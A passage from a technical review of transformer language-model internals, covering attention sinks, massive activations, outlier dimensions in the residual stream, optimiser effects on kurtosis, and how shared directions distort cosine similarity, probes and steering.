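Softmax weights sum to one, so a head has to distribute all of its attention even when no earlier token is relevant. When the first token acts as a sink, most tokens' queries score highly with its key, so it receives nearly all the weight. Its value vector is short, which makes the weighted average short too, so the head adds almost nothing to each token's vector in the residual stream.

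If an attention head gives 90% of its weight to a value vector of length 0.1 and the rest to value vectors of length 1, its output has length at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that works this way. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head makes a large change in the first case and hardly any in the second.

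### Attention on one token is nearly rank 1

If every token gave all its weight to the first, the attention matrix would have ones in its first column and zeros elsewhere. Its rows would be identical, so its rank would be 1. If every token instead gives the first token a weight of at least w, the top component holds at least

w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

of the sum of the squared singular values, wherever the remaining weight goes. This is 98.8% for w = 0.9 and 90% for w = 0.75.

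In *When Attention Collapses*, Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) count how many components it takes to explain 90% of an attention matrix's variance. In many of the deeper layers of GPT-2 Medium, Large and XLarge, no head needed more than about one. They interpret this as near-uniform averaging over the text.

The causal mask makes that interpretation unlikely. Under uniform causal attention, the second token gives each available token a weight of 1/2, while the hundredth gives each a weight of 1/100, so the rows of the attention matrix differ. With the 100 tokens that Sanyal and colleagues used, the top component would hold only about half of the total. Sinks fit the measurements better. This matters because uniform averaging makes token representations more similar, whereas a sink with a short value vector barely changes them.

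### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that the representations of sink tokens usually contain a few enormous values. They call a coordinate of a token's representation a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude.

| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Largest size | Median size |
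|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1415 and 2533 | First token; first full stop or newline | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2100 and 4743 | First token | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070 and 3398 | First token, delimiters, words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

In Llama-2-7B, massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32, and then shrink. From layer 3 onwards, attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them. In GPT-2, only the first token has them. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has them at the first full stop instead, unless the text begins with the special opening marker. Some models also have secondary sinks, which *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes as fundamentally different from the sinks at the opening marker.

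The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest activation in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether this variation matters by changing the massive activations where they first appear. Replacing them with their average values left perplexity on WikiText at 5.47 and average accuracy on five question sets at 69%. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and cut accuracy to 37%. The model therefore depends on these activations but uses them as constants, much like a learned bias.

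Massive activations differ from coordinates that are large for most tokens. In Llama-2-7B and 13B, the two kinds occupy different coordinates.

### From one early MLP to a fixed key

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations produce sinks in Llama and Qwen models. The first token attends only to itself, so each head's output for it is a fixed linear function of its normalised vector, whatever text follows. In the early layers, these outputs turn the vector towards a direction s.

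An early MLP then amplifies that direction. The MLPs in these models multiply two linear functions of the input, after passing one through a nonlinear function. For the affected tokens, the nonlinear function changes little, so the output is approximately quadratic. In a coordinate c that develops a massive activation, it is about

λ_c (s · x)²

where x is the normalised input and λ_c is very large. Doubling the component along s quadruples the output. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, which explains why they grow together and keep fixed ratios.

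Almost any token can trigger this process if it comes first. In each of seven models, over 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations in that position. Full stops and newlines can also trigger it later in a text because they attend mostly to themselves in many early-layer heads.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge in one layer, mainly from that layer's MLP. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that one coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether these activations appear. This fits the account above if s has a large component along that coordinate.

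The huge values persist because later blocks usually add numbers 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

The huge values affect attention through normalisation. Dividing a vector by its length makes its largest coordinates moderate and shrinks all the others almost to zero. Since the large coordinates have fixed ratios, the first tokens of different texts have nearly the same vector after normalisation, and therefore nearly the same key. Training can then set W_Q so that the queries of ordinary tokens score highly with this key.

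### One token among a thousand

A massive activation can change the measured spread of a whole sequence without changing how the other tokens are arranged. Suppose we take 1,000 tokens from the earlier flat-shift cloud, where vectors have a squared length of about 2,000 and an average cosine of 0.5, and replace one with a vector that has 10,000 in a single coordinate and 0 elsewhere. That coordinate is about 10,000 times the typical size, a ratio similar to that in Llama-2-7B.

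After centring, the noise in the other 999 tokens contributes about 1 million to the total squared deviation, and the one long vector contributes about 100 million.

| Measure | Ordinary tokens only | With one massive activation |
|---|---|---|
| Top component's share of variance | 0.4% | 99% |
| Participation ratio | 500 | 1.02 |
| Effective rank (variances) | 606 | 1.1 |
| Effective rank (singular values) | 805 | 235 |
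| Average cosine | 0.500 | 0.499 |

The ordinary tokens are unchanged, so the average cosine among them is still 0.5. The average over all pairs barely changes either, because the long vector appears in only 0.2% of pairs and cosine similarity ignores its length. If the ordinary tokens had a mean of 0 instead, the participation ratio would still fall to about 1, but their average cosine would stay at 0.

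A researcher can check for this effect by leaving out the sink tokens or by scaling every vector to length 1 before computing the covariance.

### Low entropy in the middle layers

In many language models, the entropy of the representations drops sharply in the middle layers and recovers later. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, attribute this "compression valley" to massive activations. They compute the entropy from the squared singular values of the uncentred matrix of all token representations in a text.

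Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the others' squared lengths. Let α be the average squared cosine between the first token and the others, weighted by the others' squared lengths. Their theorem gives a lower bound for the top singular value:

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

To prove this, we multiply X by the unit vector along the first token. The result can't be longer than σ₁. The first entry contributes M to its squared length, and the other entries together contribute αR. With c = M/R, the top component's share is therefore at least (c + α)/(c + 1). In the numerical example, c is about 50, so the share is at least 98% even if α is 0.

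In Pythia 410M, the bound was nearly exact in the middle layers, where αR was small compared with M. Across six models, drops in entropy coincided closely with jumps in the length of the first token's vector. The layer-to-layer changes in these two quantities had an average correlation of −0.9.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also removed massive activations from Llama 3 8B by deleting what the first MLP adds to the beginning-of-sequence token. Entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink fell from at least 85% to zero. This is good evidence that massive activations cause both the low entropy and the sinks in this trained model. The same doesn't hold for every model, since in some models sinks remained after the entropy had recovered.

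They also propose that models mix information in the early layers, compress it in the middle and refine it at the end. They argue that this explains why classification and retrieval work best with representations from the middle layers. But their theorem weakens that explanation, because if a single long vector produces the low entropy, the entropy doesn't show that the remaining tokens occupy fewer dimensions. One would have to measure the entropy without the first token to find out whether the others are compressed.

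The same problem could explain the bell curve that Razzhigaev and colleagues found in decoders, where anisotropy is high in the layers that typically have massive activations. Coskun and colleagues found no bell curve, and their sample of last tokens would normally exclude the sink. Repeating the original measurement without sink tokens would test this explanation.

### Sinks as a limit on mixing

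Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn sinks because sinks limit mixing between tokens, and too much mixing would make token representations too similar, as in rank collapse. They bound how much a small change to one token's input can affect another token's final representation. The bound sums over all paths through the layers from the first token to the second, and each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it. If every head gives 90% of its weight to a sink, only 10% remains for the other tokens. A change that passes between ordinary tokens twice is then scaled down to at most 1%, ignoring value matrices and MLPs. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would also change them.

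Barbero and colleagues tested the idea by changing one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best". Without the opening marker, the change altered the other tokens' representations much more, and attention was more diffuse. Final representations were also closer to their mean without the marker, especially in long prompts.

But removing the marker may damage the model in other ways. In a small model that always had the marker in first position during training, removing it eliminated the sinks and raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. So the Gemma experiment can't separate the effect of the missing sink from that of an unfamiliar input. Models trained without a fixed marker still formed sinks at the first token, so the marker isn't essential for sinks to form.

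The theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that gave the first token an average attention weight above 0.8 was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. This agrees with the prediction, but the models differ in depth, width and number of heads, so we can't tell which difference matters.

The theory also predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts, but the evidence conflicts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, changing only the context length. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths, while validation losses were similar. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and found sinks in 42% of heads with a maximum context of 256 tokens and in 46% with 1,024 or 4,096.

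These results could agree if the effect levels off quickly in large models. Another experiment is harder to reconcile with Barbero's theory. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, so that every prediction had a long context, the share of heads with sinks fell to 13%. If sinks mainly prevent too much mixing in long texts, they should have been most useful in this model. The researchers instead propose that sinks help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough for the prediction.

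### A small vector added to every token

Sinks could limit mixing and still increase anisotropy. In Llama-2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues isolated the sink tokens' contribution to an attention block's output. It was nearly identical for every token in a text and very similar across texts, so it shifts the mean of the token representations.

The shift can be small in each layer and still have a large effect on anisotropy if the layers' contributions point in similar directions. Suppose the tokens' own parts are perpendicular and have length 10, and 30 layers each add a shared vector of length 0.3. If these 30 vectors all point the same way, their sum has length 9, and the average cosine rises from 0 to 81/181, or about 0.45. If they are perpendicular to each other, the average cosine rises only to about 0.03.

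The short vectors that the sink token contributes to other tokens could raise the cosines between those tokens. This effect is separate from the low entropy that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe, which arises because the sink token's own long vector makes the variance look concentrated. Subtracting each layer's sink contribution and recomputing the average cosine of ordinary tokens would measure the effect on cosines.

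### Models without sinks

One way to remove sinks is to give heads another means of adding nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a gate:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ ⊙ sigmoid(W_G xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the token's normalised representation, W_G is a learned matrix and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The sigmoid gives numbers between 0 and 1, so a gate near 0 switches the head off for that token. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

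Gating also improved performance. In a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76. Adding a similar number of parameters elsewhere reduced it only to 5.95. The gated models also gained more than 10 points on a test of texts longer than those in training. Sinks are therefore not necessary for good performance, even on long texts. This doesn't refute the idea that sinks limit mixing, because the gate can limit it too.

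Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared several changes to their 7-billion-parameter models, including DynamicTanh, which replaces normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
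| One gate per head, computed from the token's representation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate per head, the same for every token | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalisation and DynamicTanh greatly reduced the largest activations but left the sinks in place. Training only on long contexts reduced the sinks but left the largest activations in place. Massive activations and sinks can therefore occur separately, although removing massive activations from a finished Llama model also removes its sinks. A trained model relies on the mechanism it has learned, but training from scratch under other conditions can produce a different one.

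Other designs change the softmax. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head of a small GPT-2 an extra learned key and value that don't belong to any token. The model performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations. OpenAI's GPT OSS models have a simpler version, in which each head adds a learned term to the softmax denominator:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(z) + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

GPT OSS adds an extra term to the softmax denominator, so a head's attention weights can sum to less than one and the head can give every token little weight. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found first-token sinks and massive activations in the model. They suggest that the extra term isn't enough to prevent these because it has no value vector, so the head can't use it to add a constant vector to the residual stream.

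If they are right, heads use sinks partly to add a bias, as well as to do nothing. The gating results suggest otherwise, because a gate removes most sinks even though it can shrink a head's output but can't supply a constant vector. The two explanations also lead to different predictions about anisotropy. If the bias matters, ordinary tokens in a model without sinks should have a lower average cosine, unless another part of the network supplies the same shift. If sinks mainly limit mixing and nothing replaces them, removing them should make tokens within a text more alike. Researchers could check both predictions by comparing average cosines within and between texts in gated and ungated models trained on the same data, like those of Qiu and colleagues.

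## Outlier dimensions and the reading of single coordinates

Outlier dimensions are coordinates that are unusually large or variable across most tokens, whereas massive activations are extreme values in the vectors of a few tokens. Interpreting such a coordinate on its own, from the texts where it is large, makes the most sense where the model treats coordinates separately. This happens in the middle of an MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate by itself. In the residual stream, the architecture gives almost no reason to prefer one set of axes to another, yet some axes are special in trained models.

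### Rotating the residual stream

Let R be any rotation of the d-dimensional space. Suppose we replace every stream vector x by Rx, every matrix W that reads from the stream by WRᵀ, and every matrix W′ that writes to it by RW′. The reading matrices then compute

WRᵀRx = Wx

just as before, and the writing matrices add rotated versions of their old outputs. The model's predictions stay the same, but each coordinate of the stream is now a mixture of all the old ones.

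Only LayerNorm ties the computation to the original axes. Its gain multiplies each coordinate by a different number, and subtracting the mean μ removes the component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. We can merge the gain into the next matrix, and then only the subtraction depends on the axes. A normalisation that just rescales the whole vector doesn't depend on them.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that there is little reason to expect the features of the residual stream to align with single coordinates. It uses sparse autoencoders, which learn their own directions instead.

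If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would normally be spread over many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) checked this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a batch of test text.

Elhage and colleagues also used a test that needs no threshold, the kurtosis of a single token's vector:

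K = (1/d) Σ_c ((x_c − μ)/σ)⁴

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that vector's coordinates. A random direction in high dimension has roughly normal coordinates, which gives a K of 3. A few very large coordinates raise K sharply because of the fourth power. In the trained model K was far above 3, and when the researchers applied a random rotation to the same vectors it fell to almost exactly 3.

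Kurtosis distinguishes the two artificial clouds, which none of the six earlier measures usefully separated. A typical vector has a kurtosis of 3 in the flat-shift cloud and about 225 in the one-coordinate-shift cloud. But a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary, because features aligned with the axes could also have normally distributed values.

### LayerNorm and the Adam optimiser

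Elhage and colleagues first suspected that LayerNorm caused the outliers. They trained a model whose normalisation doesn't subtract the mean and has a single gain for all coordinates. It performed as well as the original, but its outliers were at least as strong. They also considered rounding errors, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. Rotating the finished model hardly changed its loss, which makes this explanation unlikely.

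Their most informative experiment put a fixed random rotation between the stream and the blocks during training, so that the two used different axes. The heavy tails appeared along the blocks' axes, while the stream's coordinates had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. The loss barely changed, so the model didn't need special coordinates in the stream. When every read and write had its own rotation, only slight tails remained, which suggests that outliers build up when many layers share the same axes.

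This pointed to Adam, whose separate learning rates depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. On its first step, Adam moves every coordinate with a non-zero gradient by the same amount η, so a gradient of (1, 0) leads to a step of length η. If we rotate the problem by 45°, the gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the step has length 1.41η. SGD takes a step of the same length in both cases.

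Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they hadn't trained a model without it. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, trained a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories both with and without Adam. Excess kurtosis (K − 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 under SGD with momentum. They trained the SGD model for about 16 times as many steps, until it reached the same loss, so the difference isn't due to a worse model.

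The comparison is clean, but it comes from a forum post and covers only one tiny model. Caples and Neuhaus also acknowledge that it doesn't establish the mechanism. In the two-dimensional example, Adam's steps are longest along the diagonals, so unequal treatment of directions doesn't by itself explain why large values collect on the axes.

Adam's effect here is separate from its shifting of the word vectors, which comes from unequal learning rates for different tokens. Coupled Adam evens out those rates but still keeps a separate average for each coordinate, so its updates depend on the choice of axes.

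### Tests with Muon and other optimisers

Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, rescales the singular directions of the gradient matrix instead of each parameter separately (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). In its ideal form, it replaces a gradient G = UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ. Rotating G to RG rotates the update in the same way, to RUVᵀ, so Muon has no preferred axes.

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They changed the optimiser and two parts of the architecture. They gave each normalisation layer a single gain for all coordinates, and added learned matrices after the embedding and before the unembedding to spread out any outliers that the embeddings produce.

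| Optimiser | Changes to the architecture | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | None | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | None | 1,575 |
| Muon throughout | None | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | Only one of the two | 67 in one case, 703 in the other |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | Both | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam everywhere except in the embeddings made little difference. Replacing it in the embeddings too removed most of the excess but left 361, perhaps because each coordinate still had its own gain in the normalisation layers. Elhage and colleagues found that outliers also survived under Adam when all coordinates shared a single gain. The two studies suggest that neither the optimiser nor the normalisation is the only source of outliers at this scale. The first study's comparison doesn't include an Adam model with both architectural changes, so we can't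 tell how much of the final result depends on Muon.

Kurtosis stayed near zero when Park and colleagues extended training of the last configuration to a trillion tokens. That model had attention sinks but no massive activations, which is further evidence that the two can occur separately.

A broader comparison doesn't fit the simple account, in which separate scaling of each parameter is the main cause of outliers. Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters using six optimisers. They measured the ratio of the largest to the median value in the vectors that enter the unembedding. The ratio rose with the learning rate for every optimiser. Muon had the lowest ratios and Shampoo the highest, although both rescale whole matrices and, according to Park and colleagues, Shampoo reduces to Muon in a limiting case. If the simple account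 were right, Adam should have had a higher ratio than Shampoo.

Engineers care about outliers because storing a vector in 4-bit numbers requires scaling it to its largest value, which leaves little precision for the other values. But when Vlassis and colleagues compared models trained with different optimisers, they found no link between outliers and how much this rounding harmed the models. Among models with 760 million parameters and equal loss, average accuracy after rounding was 59% with Shampoo and 50% with Muon. Measuring outliers at one point in a network is evidently a poor way to predict how errors accumulate across the whole network.

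*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Adam and Muon on eight benchmarks and finds lower activation kurtosis with Muon on four, slightly higher on two and about the same on two. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports kurtosis two to three times lower in models with linear attention, which omits the softmax. So the attention mechanism, like the optimiser, seems to affect kurtosis.

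### How much each coordinate adds to cosine similarity

The contribution of coordinate c to the cosine of x and y is

x_c y_c / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

and averaging this over random pairs gives the coordinate's share of the average cosine. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel computed these shares from 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the coordinates with the largest shares and correlated the new cosines with the old ones. The squared correlation r² measures how far the remaining coordinates determine which pairs look similar.

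| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of the top coordinate | r² without the top one | r² without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A coordinate that is large and constant raises every cosine without changing which pairs are most similar, so it can have a large share of the average but little effect on r². GPT-2's top coordinate comes close to this, since removing it leaves r² at 0.82. The next two coordinates contribute only 21% of the average, but removing them as well lowers r² to 0.23, so they account for much of the variation between pairs. In BERT, a single coordinate dominates both the average and the variation.

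Timkey and van Schijndel correct for such coordinates by standardising. They subtract each coordinate's mean over a corpus and divide by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate can dominate through its offset or scale. After this correction, cosines between words agreed better with human similarity ratings in nearly every layer. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also have very high variance.

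Some of the dominant coordinates mostly reflect a token's position or whether it is a full stop. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Machina and Mercer report that Puccetti and colleagues (2022) found that outlier dimensions can also correlate with token frequency. That would be consistent with a model using a few coordinates to store how common each word is.

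### Disabling outlier dimensions

Researchers knew early on that outlier dimensions could matter to a model's performance. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) identified them from the weights instead of the activations. For most of their models, they counted a coordinate as an outlier if its LayerNorm gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base had two such coordinates, 308 and 381.

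Setting the gains and biases of the two outlier coordinates to zero in every layer changes only 48 numbers, but it raised BERT's loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling two random coordinates instead gave a loss of 2.31. Disabling the outliers in a model already fine-tuned for sentence similarity lowered its score on that task by 44 points, while disabling them before fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.6. The finished model relied on these coordinates, but a little more training was enough to compensate for their loss.

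Timkey and van Schijndel seem to contradict Kovaleva and colleagues. They set single coordinates to zero and found that the ones that dominate cosine similarity in the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly affect the predicted words. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the method, because Timkey and van Schijndel disabled a coordinate in one late layer at a time, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues disabled it in all layers at once. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was also milder in BERT, the model for which Kovaleva and colleagues give the most detailed results.

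An outlier's position has no intrinsic meaning. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that two published versions of BERT-base have outliers in different coordinates, with different signs. An interpretation of coordinate 308 therefore applies to one set of trained weights, not to the architecture.

### Outliers without anisotropy, and anisotropy without outliers

Kovaleva and colleagues thought outliers were the likely cause of BERT's anisotropy, because removing them made the representations relatively uniform. Timkey and van Schijndel went further and called anisotropy an artefact of a few coordinates rather than a property of the whole space. But Machina and Mercer found no correlation between isotropy and outlier dimensions in the final LayerNorm of their models. They report that Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) had reached a similar conclusion.

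These findings are compatible because average cosine doesn't depend on the choice of axes, whereas outlier dimensions do. Randomly rotating the cloud shifted along one coordinate removes the outlier but leaves the average cosine unchanged, so the same anisotropy now looks like a property of the whole space. Timkey and van Schijndel's decomposition shows that the shared direction lies close to a few axes in the models they studied, but not that it exists because of those axes.

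A coordinate can also be an outlier without adding much to the average cosine. Suppose one of 1,000 coordinates has a mean of 6, the others have a mean of 0, and all have a standard deviation of 1. The outlier is large on practically every token, but the average cosine is only about 36/1,036, or 0.03. With 20 such outliers, it would be about 720/1,720, or 0.42. An outlier with a huge variance but a mean of 0 has an expected contribution of zero.

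Counting outliers therefore can't predict the average cosine, even though a single outlier can produce nearly all of it in a particular model. Predicting it requires comparing the squared mean of each outlier with the squared length of the whole vector.

### A coordinate that is always large

In the one-coordinate-shift cloud, the shifted coordinate has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 1. It is close to 30 for every token, in chemistry texts, recipes and computer code alike. That is about 30 times the typical size of the other coordinates, so a researcher who looked only at chemistry texts might mistake the coordinate for a chemistry detector. Subtracting the mean turns a value of 31.5 on some chemical term into 1.5, which about 7% of all tokens exceed.

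Centring also matters for ablation, in which one overwrites a coordinate and observes the effect on the model. Setting this coordinate to 0 moves it 30 standard deviations from its usual value. It also cuts the vector's squared length from about 1,900 to 1,000, so the next normalisation makes all the other coordinates 38% larger. Either change might make the model fail, even if it never used the coordinate to distinguish between texts. Setting the coordinate to its usual value of 30 instead removes only the variation between texts.

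Setting the massive activations in Llama-2-7B to zero had a very different effect from setting them to their averages. This difference may also explain the large effects of removing outliers in BERT, since Kovaleva and colleagues set them to zero.

### Two coordinates that move together

Centring doesn't help when two coordinates vary together. Suppose coordinates a and b each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.95, and the property of interest depends only on a. A linear probe, which predicts the property from a weighted sum of coordinates, should assign a weight of 1 to a and 0 to b.

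Other weights with the same sum would fit the data almost as well, because the variance of a − b is only 0.1, compared with 3.9 for a + b. The standard error of each weight is 3.2 times as large as it would be if the coordinates were uncorrelated (1/√(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 3.2).

Probes usually also include a penalty on large weights, which favours an even split. With a mild ridge penalty (0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, added to the mean squared error), the expected weights are about 0.64 for a and 0.31 for b. A researcher who reads these weights as importance would conclude that b matters about half as much as a, although b has no role.

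Ablation can distinguish a from b, but only by whether the model uses them. If later layers use only a, overwriting b has no effect. If they can use either, overwriting one at a time may have no effect, making both look unimportant. Overwriting one coordinate can also create a state the model has never encountered. When a and b are both 2, setting a to 0 makes them differ by 2, more than six times the usual standard deviation of the difference. A drop in performance could then be caused by the unusual combination of values.

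Anisotropy makes such correlations common. Suppose the dominant direction in the stretched cloud has components of equal size in all 1,000 coordinates. Each coordinate then has a variance of about 10, of which 9 comes from that direction, so every pair has a correlation of 0.9 or −0.9. Massive activations have a similar effect on sink tokens, because the affected coordinates grow together in fixed ratios. Whitening would remove the correlations, but each whitened coordinate is generally a mixture of the original ones, so it no longer measures a single original coordinate.

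### Massive activations as controls

Despite these difficulties, Roh, Cho and Kim propose in *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) that the coordinates with the largest activations are interpretable units that researchers can use to control a model. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B-it, which has 2,304 coordinates, and with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each subject, they used 50 questions to select coordinates and another 50 for testing.

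They score coordinate j by averaging its value over the tokens of each prompt, taking the absolute value, and then averaging over prompts and layers:

s_j = mean over layers and prompts of |mean over tokens of h_j|

The 100 highest-scoring coordinates are the candidates for that subject. On average, they included 89% of the ten or so coordinates whose removal hurt accuracy most.

Setting the top-scoring coordinate to zero in every layer lowered accuracy by 11 points in Gemma and 38 points in Qwen3-8B. The effect was very concentrated in Qwen, where zeroing the fifth-ranked coordinate lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Because these ablations replace very large values with zero, they can't show whether the coordinates carry knowledge of a subject or just a constant that the model depends on.

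A control experiment gives better evidence of specialisation. Roh and colleagues compared removing a subject's own coordinate with removing the coordinate of the same rank from a different, randomly chosen subject. At the third rank, removing the subject's own coordinate lowered performance by 5.2 points, while removing the other subject's lowered it by 1.9. At the tenth rank, the drops were 3.4 and 1.8 points.

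Roh and colleagues also interpret some coordinates by listing the tokens on which they are largest. Coordinate 1046 responds to numbers and arithmetic symbols in mathematics questions, and 2106 to terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation" in biology questions. Of the 100 tokens on which 2106 was largest in the biology set, 73% were biological terms. In the mathematics set, most of its top tokens were general words, which Roh and colleagues take as a sign that the coordinate is specific to biology. However, mathematics questions contain few biological terms, so the share of such terms would drop for nearly any coordinate.

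Coordinate 334 shows how raw values can mislead. It had the highest score in both biology and mathematics, and was described as a marker of the topic. In one biology prompt its value was 147 on the word "biology", only about a quarter above its average size of 115 over the biology prompts. In another prompt it reached 121 on the word "the". The score favours coordinates that are large everywhere because it doesn't subtract a mean over all subjects.

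Roh and colleagues steer the model by adding a vector to its representations as it runs. The vector is the average representation of prompts the model answered correctly minus the average of those it answered wrongly, and they add only its components along the selected coordinates. This raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average, compared with 1.5 points for the whole vector. It did better in 34 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 18.

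With 50 test questions per subject, a gain of 3.1 points is about one and a half more correct answers. Roh and colleagues report the best result over all the settings they tried for each method. If a setting changed four of the 50 answers at random, the best of five independent settings would gain about 4.5 points on average, even with no real effect. Both methods benefit from this selection, but the restricted one may benefit more if its settings included the number of coordinates. Choosing the settings on separate questions would give a fairer estimate.

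In an experiment on refusals, steering with only the selected coordinates also changed the model's behaviour more than steering with the whole vector. Steering with the same number of random coordinates had a much weaker effect. But the selected coordinates are the largest and probably contain much of the steering vector's length, so at the same nominal strength the random ones would push the model less. Matching the length of the two pushes would show whether the choice of coordinates matters beyond their size.

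Roh and colleagues acknowledge that a single coordinate can respond to several unrelated things, and that their method may not suit tasks without clear subject boundaries, such as creative writing. Given their results, large coordinates are an easy place to start looking for ways to influence a model. To interpret one of them, a researcher would still have to centre it, compare it across subjects and test it separately from the coordinates that vary with it.

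## What shared directions do to similarity scores, probes and steering, and what corrections achieve

A vector that all tokens share can also affect methods that use whole representations instead of single coordinates. It squeezes cosine similarities into a narrow range, but it hardly affects a well-trained linear probe and cancels exactly in the most common steering method.

### Cosines in a narrow range

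Suppose that every representation is the sum of a shared vector m with a squared length of 19 and an individual part with a squared length of 1, perpendicular to m. For two tokens with individual parts e and f,

cos(m + e, m + f) = (19 + e · f) / 20

| Individual parts | Cosine | Cosine after subtracting m |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 0.90 | −1 |
| Unrelated | 0.95 | 0 |
| Identical | 1.00 | 1 |

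Two tokens that share only m look very similar, and even two with opposite individual parts have a cosine of 0.90. In general, the cosine between two tokens is A + (1 − A) cos(e, f), where A is the average cosine. A fixed threshold for "similar", such as 0.9, is therefore useless here, but the order of the pairs doesn't change, so the cosine still shows which of two pairs is closer.

Ranking pairs by cosine can give a different order when their individual parts differ in length. If the shared part has a squared length of 19, a pair whose individual parts have a squared length of 1 and a cosine of 0.5 gets an overall cosine of 19.5/20 = 0.975. A pair whose individual parts have a squared length of 4 and a cosine of 0.8 gets 22.2/23 = 0.965, so the pair with less similar individual parts scores higher. Rounding can also change the order. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language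 models, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so at an average cosine of 0.99, all possible similarities would fall on about six values.

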